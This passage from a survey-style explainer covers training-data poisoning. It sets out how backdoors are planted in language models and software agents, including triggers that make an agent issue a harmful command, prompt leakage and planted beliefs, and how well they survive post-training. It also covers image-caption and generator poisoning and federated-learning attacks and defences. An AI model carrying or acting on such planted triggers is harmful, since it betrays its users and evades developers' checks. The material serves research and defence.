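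In a real network, no parameter serves only the trigger, so clean training also disturbs $b$ a little. That fits what Souly and colleagues saw during clean pretraining, when their language-switching backdoor decayed slowly. Training directly against the planted behaviour worked much better than clean training. After they trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the success rate to below 30%.

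### The first direct test

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* describes the first experiment to poison pretraining and then measure the effect after post-training. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, using the design of the open model OLMo. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo run, and 0.1% of the tokens were poison. The poison imitated chats in the formats of five existing chatbots, none of which matched the format the researchers used later. They post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by preference training.

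The team planted four behaviours in separate models:

- **Gibberish after a trigger** persisted. Poisoned models produced it on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and were indistinguishable from clean models without it.
- **Repeating the prompt after a trigger**, which could expose confidential instructions, also persisted. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it leaked more text than a handwritten request did from clean models.
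- **Altered beliefs** persisted without any trigger. The team chose 100 comparisons, half between products and half between facts such as the lengths of two rivers. On new questions about them, poisoned models more often gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative.
- **Answering harmful requests after a trigger** didn't measurably persist. Poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones.

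The researchers also reduced the poisoning rate for the gibberish attack in tenfold steps. The attack was about as strong at 0.01% of tokens as at 0.1%, and it still clearly worked after post-training at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens out of 100 billion.

The failure of the safety bypass is harder to interpret. The trigger still affected the poisoned models, often making them incoherent, and the researchers suggest that models with so little pretraining may have been unable to learn the full behaviour. A remark by Souly and colleagues points to another possible reason. Before safety training, a model already tends to continue a harmful request with harmful text, so it can predict the poisoned answer without using the trigger. In the simple model, $b$ would stay small, and later training in refusal would lower $a$ for every harmful request. Gibberish, by contrast, almost never follows ordinary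 text, so the model has to rely on the trigger to predict it.

### Erased or only suppressed

An attacker can avoid that problem by planting the safety bypass during fine-tuning, when the model is learning to refuse. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues did this with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (90 of 4,500) gave the bypass a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then brought that rate close to zero at every model size.

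However, the backdoor was partly dormant. In one version of preference training, developers train a separate reward model to score answers, then train the language model to earn high scores. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 5% of the reward model's data, it had a negligible effect on an otherwise clean language model, but it restored the backdoor in the larger models that had also been poisoned during fine-tuning. An additional round of clean preference training between the two poisoned stages largely prevented this, so repeated clean training can make a dormant backdoor much harder to revive.

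Signs of a backdoor can also remain inside a model that behaves normally. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into an 8-billion-parameter model that uses software tools. To simulate a defender who doesn't know the trigger, they added a second backdoor, which erased about 56% of the originals. They then trained the model to ignore the second backdoor, which eliminated almost all of the rest. In one repaired model they examined, the intermediate layers still represented words associated with the original trigger. Such traces show that normal outputs are weak evidence of complete removal, though they don't prove that anyone could reactivate the behaviour.

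### A backdoor in a software agent

Hu and colleagues planted a harmful command for their agents to run on the user's computer, a more serious kind of output than text. For their main experiment, they pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% poison. That is roughly 500,000 short documents, compared with 250 in the gibberish experiments. They then turned the models into command-line agents in three stages without poison: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check.

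The attacks used two kinds of trigger. A rare trigger is an odd string that the attacker has to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. An ordinary trigger is innocuous text that the target's own users naturally include in their requests, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the agent is in use.

The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the harmful command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs. The poisoned documents in these runs stated the link between trigger and action as fact.

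| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
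| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. A freshly pretrained model hasn't learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Once it was fine-tuned on that format, the model could act on what it had learned from the poison. The two later training stages had little further effect.

Counting any success in 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances, but it gives much higher figures than measuring success per attempt. Per attempt, the final success rates at 4 billion parameters were 50.9% with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, a 1.8% chance per attempt would have produced at least one success on $1 - 0.982^{32}$, or 44%, of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a small share of the prompts.

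The type of poison mattered even more than the trigger. When the poison was imitated dialogues in which an agent obeyed the trigger, the final figures at 4 billion parameters were 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and 0.0% for the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that dialogues teach a pattern of response, which clean dialogues later overwrite, while stated rules teach something closer to a belief, which clean data never contradict. They didn't test this explanation directly. The rule-stating documents also came in 50 styles and the dialogues in only 20, so variety may account for some of the difference. Rules stated in ordinary prose are also harder for a defender to filter out than imitated dialogues.

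Controls confirmed that the poison caused the behaviour. Models pretrained without poison never produced the command, even when the trigger was present. After post-training, poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-trigger tasks when the trigger was removed. They also scored about the same as clean models on ordinary benchmarks.

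The two triggers are harder to compare because the researchers tested them on different kinds of requests. They tested the rare trigger on routine tasks such as searching files, and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. They tested the ordinary trigger on requests to set up software, where the harmful command looks much more like a normal step. This difference may explain some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The reported controls don't include setup requests without the trigger, which would have helped to separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the request.

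The attack was much weaker with less poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, the success rate was 1.4%, and only 0.07% per attempt. This result came from a single run of a 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger. That model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

### A planted preference that faded

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many planted comments would reach a training corpus, also tested how such comments could affect a model. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, using three pairs of companies. They then fine-tuned the models on clean instructions and tested which company each model favoured in new comparisons, based on the probabilities it assigned to two answers that were identical except for the company.

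With 0.1% poison, the preference was about equally strong in all the pretrained models, but less of it remained in the larger ones after later training. The middle columns show the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
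| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

The larger models kept less even though they had seen more poison, since each model's training text grew in proportion to its size. Lower poisoning rates didn't change the final effect much. At 1.3 billion parameters, a rate of 0.001% produced a preference of 11.2 points after pretraining and 2.3 after instruction tuning, and the latter is almost the same as with a hundred times more poison. With only 20 new comparisons per pair of companies, differences of a point or two between the larger models mean little.

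Some of the drop may reflect a change in question format rather than forgetting. Graf and colleagues questioned each pretrained model in the same format as its poison, but questioned the fine-tuned models in a new chat format. A preference tied to the original format would look weaker after this change even if the model had kept it. The poison's format made some difference at the largest size, where the final effect was 2.6 points for text labelled as a chat, 2.2 for labelled questions and answers, and −0.3 for the same kind of text without labels.

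Other tendencies without a trigger have lasted longer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how text about AI affects a model's behavior, reports that tendencies learned in pretraining persisted through post-training and remained stable during a further 728 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. The lack of a trigger therefore doesn't by itself explain why the company preferences faded.

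### Whether larger models retain more

The agent experiments suggest that poison persists more in larger models, while the preference experiments suggest the opposite. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways for either result to refute the other.

| | *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million to 7 billion | 600 million to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
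| Pretraining text | 100 billion tokens at every size | 100 billion tokens at every size | About 40 tokens per parameter |
| Planted behaviour | Four kinds | One harmful command | Preference for a company |
| Form of the poison | Imitated chats | Stated rules or imitated dialogues | Questions and answers |
| Clean post-training | Fine-tuning, preference training | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
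| Effect of model size | Prompt leakage rose, no clear pattern otherwise | Persistence rose | Persistence fell |

The most important difference is probably the kind of behaviour. The agent backdoor requires a model to retain the link between a particular cue and a particular command, and larger models may be better at retaining such rare associations. Prompt leakage, which also depends on a trigger and an exact response, became stronger with size too. The company preference modestly shifted the likelihood of two fluent answers, which fine-tuning could reverse with much smaller changes.

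The measure of success explains less of the difference in results. Counting any success in 32 attempts exaggerates how reliable the agent backdoor was, but the trend also appears in success per attempt, which rose from 0.7% to 10.9% and then 50.9% with the ordinary trigger. Longer post-training doesn't seem to be the reason either, because preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed the agent results. The poison's form could matter more. With imitated dialogues, which are closer to the text that Graf and colleagues used, the ordinary trigger's success reached only 3.2% at the largest size.

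The amount of clean text is another complication. Hu and colleagues gave every model 100 billion tokens in their main experiment, so the smallest received about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. The steady rise with size disappeared in their runs with 50,000 documents, where they matched each corpus to the model's size, but those were single runs and chance has a large influence. In the main experiment, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24% to 84%. All three runs at 4 billion parameters scored above 84%, so the rise with size is convincing for this trigger, but the ranges overlap for the rare one.

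Studies of backdoors planted during fine-tuning also give mixed evidence on whether backdoors last better in larger models. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that such backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models. But *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that after clean fine-tuning, one type of backdoor kept up to 91% of its effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. Another type, which the attacker creates by editing the model's parameters, lasted better in larger models.

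Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own largest model, but they are extrapolating from three model sizes to systems orders of magnitude larger. Commercial developers could test this by planting harmless backdoors at several poisoning rates in their large pretraining runs and checking which ones still work after post-training, as *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* recommends.

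## Poisoning models that learn from images and captions

An attacker who poisons an ordinary image classifier may have to get past the people who label the images. Many newer models learn from images and captions collected from the web, and nobody checks those captions one by one. The attacker can therefore link an image to the wrong text by publishing it with a false caption, without the disguises that clean-label attacks need.

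### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million such pairs, according to *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025). It consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers $u$, and the other turns a caption into a list $v$ of the same length. Training takes the pairs in batches. It pulls each image's numbers towards those of its own caption and pushes them away from those of the other captions, a method known as contrastive learning. If all the lists have length 1, the loss for image $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs is

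$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(u_i \cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

The full loss adds a similar term that compares each caption with all the images. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

Suppose a batch has two captions, one about a cat and one about basketball, and a cat photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second. With $\tau = 0.5$, the photograph's loss is 0.18 if it is paired with the cat caption. If an attacker has paired it with the basketball caption, the loss is 1.78, and training lowers it by making the photograph more similar to that caption. After training, a user can classify an image by choosing the closest of several captions, such as "a photo of a basketball", so the cat photograph may be classified as a basketball.

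*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) measured how few poisoned pairs an attack needs. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million image-caption pairs from the web. For each test, they chose a random image and a random class out of 1,000, then added copies of the image to the training set with captions about that class. With three poisoned pairs, 40% of models assigned the image to the chosen class. In a dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time.

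The captions had to vary because training can reduce the loss on a false pair by moving either the image's embedding or the caption's embedding towards the other, and only moving the image's embedding helps this attacker. When the same image appears with several different captions, moving its embedding is easier than moving all of theirs. Carlini and Terzis found suitable captions by searching the dataset for the class name.

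In a backdoor experiment, the attacker put a small checkered patch on 300 different images and gave them captions about the target class. The trained model then assigned new images with the patch to that class about half the time.

 

The number of poisoned images mattered more than the size of the dataset, as Souly and colleagues later found for language models. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset held 50,000 image-caption pairs or 3 million. With 75, it weakened once the dataset passed a million pairs. Larger networks were easier to backdoor, although the largest one tested had only about 30 million parameters.

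An attacker who buys expired domains controls only the images, but one who publishes new pages also controls the captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* generates poisoned captions.

Such backdoors may be easy to find. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that a trained model places poisoned examples in much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones. Standard outlier detectors could use this difference to clean a dataset the size of Conceptual Captions in 15 minutes on four processors. Huang and colleagues also found an accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions, and a popular open model had learned it.

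### Learning from images alone

Some models learn from images without captions. Training makes two altered copies of each image, called views, for instance by cropping it at random and changing its colours. The model learns to represent these two views similarly and views of different images differently. The attacker has no text to falsify, so *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) considers this kind of poisoning harder than poisoning image-caption pairs.

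The attacker can still exploit the rule that two views of one image belong together. CorruptEncoder does this by building images with an object from the target class in one area and the trigger in another. Sometimes one random crop contains only the object and the other only the trigger, so training teaches the model to represent the two similarly. If each crop has a 30% chance of showing only the object and a 30% chance of showing only the trigger, such a pair occurs in $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 18\%$ of passes over the image.

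The backdoor can carry over to a classifier that a developer trains on top of such a network. According to *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), the CorruptEncoder attack needs to poison only a small part of the unlabelled data. A defence called PatchSearch looks for poisoned images and removes them before training.

### Corrupting one concept in an image generator

Text-to-image models also learn from captioned pictures, but they produce images instead of classifying them. Their training sets are very large, but an attacker can still poison what they learn about one subject, because few of the pictures show it. If a dataset has 500,000 images and 200 of them show a particular breed of dog, an attacker who adds 200 more supplies half of the model's examples of that breed with only 0.04% of the data.

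Nightshade, a tool that Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago published in 2024, exploits this scarcity. To make a model draw statues when asked for cats, it starts with a cat picture $x$ and a statue picture $a$, and looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta \; \|F(x + \delta) - F(a)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to a limit on visible change}$$

Here $F$ is the part of the generator that turns images into features. The resulting image still looks like a cat and can keep an accurate caption, but its features are close to a statue's. Shafahi and colleagues used the same method, called feature collision, against classifiers.

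Shan and colleagues trained one image generator from scratch and further trained three others: Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd. Corrupting a concept took 500 to 1,000 pictures with plainly wrong captions, while their Nightshade attack needed fewer than 100 pictures on SDXL. The damage also spread to related concepts, so poisoning "dog" affected pictures of puppies and huskies. Attacking many concepts at once damaged the model's images in general.

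This spread helps someone who wants to make a model less useful, but it can expose an attacker who wants to stay hidden. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) studied poison that makes a generator produce unsafe images from harmless prompts. The poison also affected prompts the attacker hadn't chosen, particularly those for similar concepts.

### Glaze, Nightshade and the artists' case

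Glaze, an earlier tool from the same group, protects an artist's style from people who collect the artist's work and fine-tune a ready-made generator to imitate it. In *Glaze* (2023), the artist adds a faint "cloak" to each picture before posting it. A model trained on the cloaked pictures learns the wrong style, and its imitations look recognisably different from the artist's work. Glaze therefore protects the person who uses it, whereas Nightshade, which attacks a concept, works only if enough poisoned pictures of that concept enter a training set.

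Supporters see the tools as a source of leverage for artists. In The Markup's *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023), Shan argued that artists have so little power that anything would help. In The Week's *Nightshade*, Ben Zhao, another developer, says the issue is consent and compensation. Nightshade is meant to impose a cost on companies that ignore copyright notices and requests not to collect images. Zhao told Scientific American that companies may prefer to pay for licences if poison makes scraped data expensive to clean.

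That argument holds even if Nightshade never ruins a commercial model. A company that detects treated pictures and discards them has still stopped training on them, which is what many of the artists want. Artists face a more serious problem if a company can remove the changes and use the pictures anyway.

### Removing the protection

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) showed in *LightShed* that the changes protection tools make to pictures can be detected and removed. Because the tools are public, anyone can run them on ordinary pictures and collect as many before-and-after examples as they like. LightShed learns from these examples what the changes look like, identifies treated pictures and subtracts the changes. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones. They also report that LightShed worked against Glaze and that one model could recognise the output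 of several tools. The University of Cambridge counted almost nine million downloads of Glaze and Nightshade.

Someone removing the protection may not even need to study the tool that added it. In 2024, Hönig and colleagues introduced "noisy upscaling", which adds random noise to a picture and then has a generative model fill in the detail. The Glaze team confirmed that this removed much of the protection from Glaze's first version and some from its second, and released an update. The team said the method also destroys part of the original art, especially in textured work, but that flat and smooth styles are more vulnerable. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can now defeat such schemes, and predicts that these models will improve.

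Hönig and colleagues argued that tools such as Glaze give artists a false sense of security. The Glaze team compares them to antivirus software, which is useful even though attackers sometimes get past it, and says that artists can treat their pictures again after each update. But an update can't protect copies that someone has already downloaded, so the comparison is more convincing for new work than for old. Unlearnable examples have the same weakness.

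Nightshade's poison may also have little effect on models it wasn't made for. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, say that poison built around one model's features probably does little to other models. This concession carries more weight because Shan and Zhao co-wrote the paper.

### Fooling the software that writes captions

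Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 text-to-image models and found that every documented one since DALL-E 3 in 2023 used captions written by a vision-language model, which takes images as input and produces text. These captions replace any false ones an attacker has supplied, but the attacker can try to fool the captioning model instead.

| Poison meant to turn "cat" into statues | What the picture shows | Training caption | Main obstacle |
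|---|---|---|---|
| False caption | A statue | "Cat", from the attacker | The captioner replaces it |
| Nightshade | A cat with a statue's features | "Cat", correctly | The attacker must know the generator's features |
| Adversarial mislabelling | A slightly altered statue | "Cat", from the fooled captioner | The attacker must fool the captioner |

Wu and colleagues changed each pixel of a picture by at most 16 out of 255. They used the same kind of optimisation as Nightshade, but applied it to the captioner's features. Three open captioners gave the attacker's caption to between 71% and 93% of the pictures. After fine-tuning on 125 successfully mislabelled pictures per concept, Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX failed to draw the requested concept 94–99% of the time, compared with 9% for an unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1.

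The team attacked 25 concepts at once, so 3,125 of the 12,500 pictures in each of those fine-tuning sets, or a quarter, were poisoned. With only 25 poisoned pictures per concept, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed 58% of the time. A single run that trained the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch is better evidence about large-scale training. Poison made up about 2.5% of its roughly 500,000 pictures, and the model failed 97% of the time.

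Simple defences worked until attackers adapted to them. Compressing each picture as a JPEG before captioning cut the mislabelling rate to zero, but pictures optimised to survive compression raised it to 89%. A filter that checked whether picture and caption matched caught all of the original poison but only 6% of the adapted poison. The attackers who adapted had full knowledge of the defences, and the tests used the four pairs of concepts that were easiest to attack.

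A stronger cleaning method used a diffusion model to remove the alterations and reduced mislabelling to 1.7%. It also blurred the detail that captioners rely on, and developers applying a common quality threshold would have discarded over a quarter of the dataset. Cleaning 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one graphics processor.

The attack also worked on commercial captioning services whose inner workings the team couldn't inspect. Microsoft's mislabelled 42% of the altered pictures and Google's 45%. An attacker can query these services to find which pictures work and publish only those. After the team disclosed the results, Microsoft replied that the findings had no security impact.

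### Poisoning vision-language models

Vision-language models are vulnerable to poisoned training data. In 2024, *Shadowcast* used normal-looking images with matching text to make such models confuse Donald Trump with Joe Biden or describe images misleadingly. *DPOison-VL* (2026) attacks preference training instead. It targets versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and changes each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

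Poison can also make a model leak other people's data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) targeted 100 of the 200,000 examples used to train three vision-language models and added 100 poisoned examples for each target. The success rate for extracting the targets' secrets rose from 1–7% to 98%, while the models' accuracy on ordinary validation data stayed the same. The attack used 10,000 poisoned examples, nearly 5% of the training set. That share is far more than an outsider could easily place in a web-scale corpus, but it is plausible for a small fine-tuning set with many contributors.

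## Malicious participants in federated learning and fake users in recommender systems

Some systems learn directly from their users, who supply the training data or do part of the training. An attacker can poison such a system by taking part in it, without having to get poisoned data through a crawler and its filters. The damage depends on how much influence each participant has and how many participants the attacker controls.

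### How one client can control an average

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, give three examples: next-word prediction on Google's phone keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri, and credit risk prediction at WeBank, a Chinese bank. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each client trains the model on local data and returns an update $u_i$, which is the resulting change in the parameters. The server adds the average update to the model:

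$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, u_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the client's share of the data used in that round. If ten clients have equal amounts of data, every weight is 1/10.

Suppose nine honest clients send updates that would raise one parameter by 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, averaging 1. If a tenth client sends −19, the average becomes (9 − 19)/10 = −1, and the parameter moves in the wrong direction. To make the average equal any number $v$, the attacker sends $10v - 9$. Changing how much each client counts in the average wouldn't solve the problem. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof that no linear combination of updates can withstand even one malicious client.

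The attacker can use the same trick to plant a backdoor. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compares 15 attacks and 17 defences, describes an attack called model replacement. The attacker trains a backdoored copy of the model and multiplies the difference between the copy and the current shared model by roughly the number of participants. Averaging divides the difference by the same number, so the new shared model is close to the backdoored copy. This works best late in training, when the honest updates are small.

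### Poisoned data and crafted updates

An attacker who can change only a client's data is limited to the updates that the client's software computes from that data. An attacker who controls the software can send any numbers as the update, which is called model poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function $\max(x, y)$, whose slope with respect to $x$ is always 0 or 1. An attacker could send a slope of 5 by crafting the update directly, but not by changing the training data.

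Crafted updates are more powerful than poisoned data but harder to send, because the attacker has to break into each device and keep control of it. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to poison the data of up to 0.1% of clients but to control the updates of only 0.01%.

Many backdoor attacks combine the two methods. Zhang and colleagues describe one in which each malicious client trains on a different piece of the trigger, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. Another, Neurotoxin, mainly changes parameters that honest clients rarely update, so that their later training is less likely to erase the backdoor.

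### Robust aggregation

A server can limit the damage by replacing the average with a rule that gives outliers less influence. The table shows the results of applying the main rules to the ten updates above, using a norm limit of 1.5 and assuming that one client is malicious. The last column shows the accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured without an attack, on CIFAR-10 images divided unevenly among 1,000 clients.

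| Rule | What the server does | Result for the ten updates | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Takes the mean | −1.00 | 86.6% |
| Norm limit | Shrinks any update longer than the limit, then averages | 0.75 | 86.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the median for each parameter separately | 0.95 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, drops the $m$ highest and $m$ lowest values and averages the rest | 0.95 | 86.6% |
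| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours | 0.9 to 1.1 | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum | Selects several updates in this way and averages them | About 1 | 86.2% |

Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to its $n - m - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $m$ is the assumed number of malicious clients, and keeps the update with the lowest score. This discards every other client's update, which probably explains Krum's low accuracy when clients have different data. Trimmed mean and both versions of Krum also require a guess for $m$, which the norm limit doesn't need. The norm limit takes hardly more computation than averaging, whereas Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of clients in a round.

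These rules can conflict with privacy. Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The server then can't sort individual updates or measure the distances between them without further cryptography.

### Attacks that stay within normal variation

Honest updates differ because clients have different data. An attacker can exploit this by having several clients send the same slightly wrong update. The attack known as "A Little Is Enough" estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest updates for each parameter and sends

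$$u_{\text{bad}} = \mu - z\sigma, \qquad \Phi(z) = \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - m}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, $\Phi(z) = 49/80$ and $z$ is about 0.29. Around 31 of the 80 honest updates are then even lower than the malicious ones. Together with the 20 malicious updates they make up a majority, and the median falls exactly on the attacker's value.

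Sending huge numbers would move the median about as far, but a small shift in the malicious updates doesn't stand out. The resulting change in the median can still reverse training, because the mean honest update $\mu$ shrinks as the model improves, while the differences between clients, measured by $\sigma$, remain. If $\mu$ has fallen to $0.2\sigma$, the median becomes $0.2\sigma - 0.29\sigma = -0.09\sigma$, and the parameter moves the wrong way.

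Rules that compare whole updates are vulnerable to a similar attack. The Min-Max attack places the malicious update as far as possible from the honest mean, while keeping its distance from every honest update no greater than the largest distance between two honest updates. Suppose that honest updates vary independently, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters. Each is then about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the mean, and any two are about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. A malicious update at distance $r$ from the mean is about $\sqrt{r^2 + \sigma^2 d}$ from each honest one, so $r$ can be as large as about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is equivalent to shifting every parameter by one standard deviation.

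The mathematical guarantees behind many robust rules limit how far the result can be from the honest mean, but don't ensure that it points in the same direction. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), the first systematic study of such attacks, found that they substantially raised the error rates of four supposedly robust methods. *GuardFed* reports that defences based on similarity get much weaker when clients have different kinds of data, since honest updates then look like outliers too.

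### Whether realistic attackers can do much damage

Most of those attacks assumed that the attacker controlled 20% or more of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. They simulated attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, using 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which the server chose 25 to 50 per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 at random, only about one round in 200 includes a malicious client.

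The table shows the accuracy they report with plain averaging on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase).

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Crafted updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives losses of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for crafted updates. The paper also measures damage in a way that favours the defender, by comparing the highest accuracy the model reached in any round with and without the attack. A model ruined by one enormous update late in training could therefore still score well. To get that accuracy in practice, a developer would have to notice the collapse and restore an earlier copy.

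The results with robust rules are more convincing. With a norm limit, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, realistic attacks lowered accuracy by at most about one point. Even when 1% of clients were malicious, the loss was below one point in most settings. When Shejwalkar and colleagues continued the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than 5 points under the norm limit and was unaffected under the other two rules. Limiting how much data each client can contribute was also effective against poisoned data.

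They treat federated learning between organisations separately. Up to about 100 banks or hospitals may train a model together, and all of them take part in every round. Poisoned data had no effect in these tests, even with plain averaging. The researchers didn't test crafted updates because they thought it unlikely that an attacker could break into a professionally run organisation and stay there, or that an organisation would risk its contract by cheating. This argument rests on incentives, and a single dishonest or hacked member would disprove it.

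#### Fake clients

The argument about cost doesn't apply if the attacker can create fake clients. *MPAF* (2022) proposed an attack in which these clients repeatedly push the shared model towards a random one, without needing any honest client's data. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that developers keep fake accounts out.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, argue that each assumption is right for some systems. Google's keyboard and Siri have protections against mass registration of fake clients, so an attacker has to compromise real devices and will probably control less than 1% of them. An application on a less secure platform may accept fake clients that the attacker runs in phone emulators on a single computer, and these could make up more than 10% of all clients. In a combined attack, the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image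 generator on their data, and uses the generated images to make the fake clients' updates more harmful.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out because more than a third of the parameters in the malicious updates changed direction from one round to the next. A hundred updates of equal size in random directions add up to only about ten in the same direction. Their attack, PoisonedFL, chooses a random direction at the start and keeps to it. If the shared model doesn't move that way, the fake clients send smaller updates to get past the defence.

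PoisonedFL defeated eight defences and in many cases left the model no better than random guessing. One of those defences flags clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, which doesn't help against an attack that relies on consistent updates. However, the default setting had one fake client for every five real ones. The result is a serious warning for services that anyone can join with an emulator, but it doesn't contradict what Shejwalkar and colleagues found for services that check devices.

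#### Backdoors under practical conditions

Shejwalkar and colleagues didn't test backdoors, which can succeed without lowering overall accuracy. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested six backdoor attacks with 100 clients. The server chose ten clients at random each round, whereas many earlier experiments guaranteed the attacker a fixed number of places. With random selection, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 clients to be 99% sure of getting four of the ten places. Chen and colleagues made only 1–10% of clients malicious, didn't let them scale up their updates, and simulated slow devices and dropped connections.

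Under these conditions the attacks became much less predictable. Several still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles. On hospital records, one remained effective while three others did poorly. On shopping records, an attack that split the trigger between clients succeeded at one particular share of malicious clients, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at the same point, which would have exposed the attack. Controlling more clients didn't always make an attack more effective.

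These tests used plain averaging because most developers use it. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer any robust aggregation rule. Norm limits require so little computation that it is hard to justify this omission on computational grounds.

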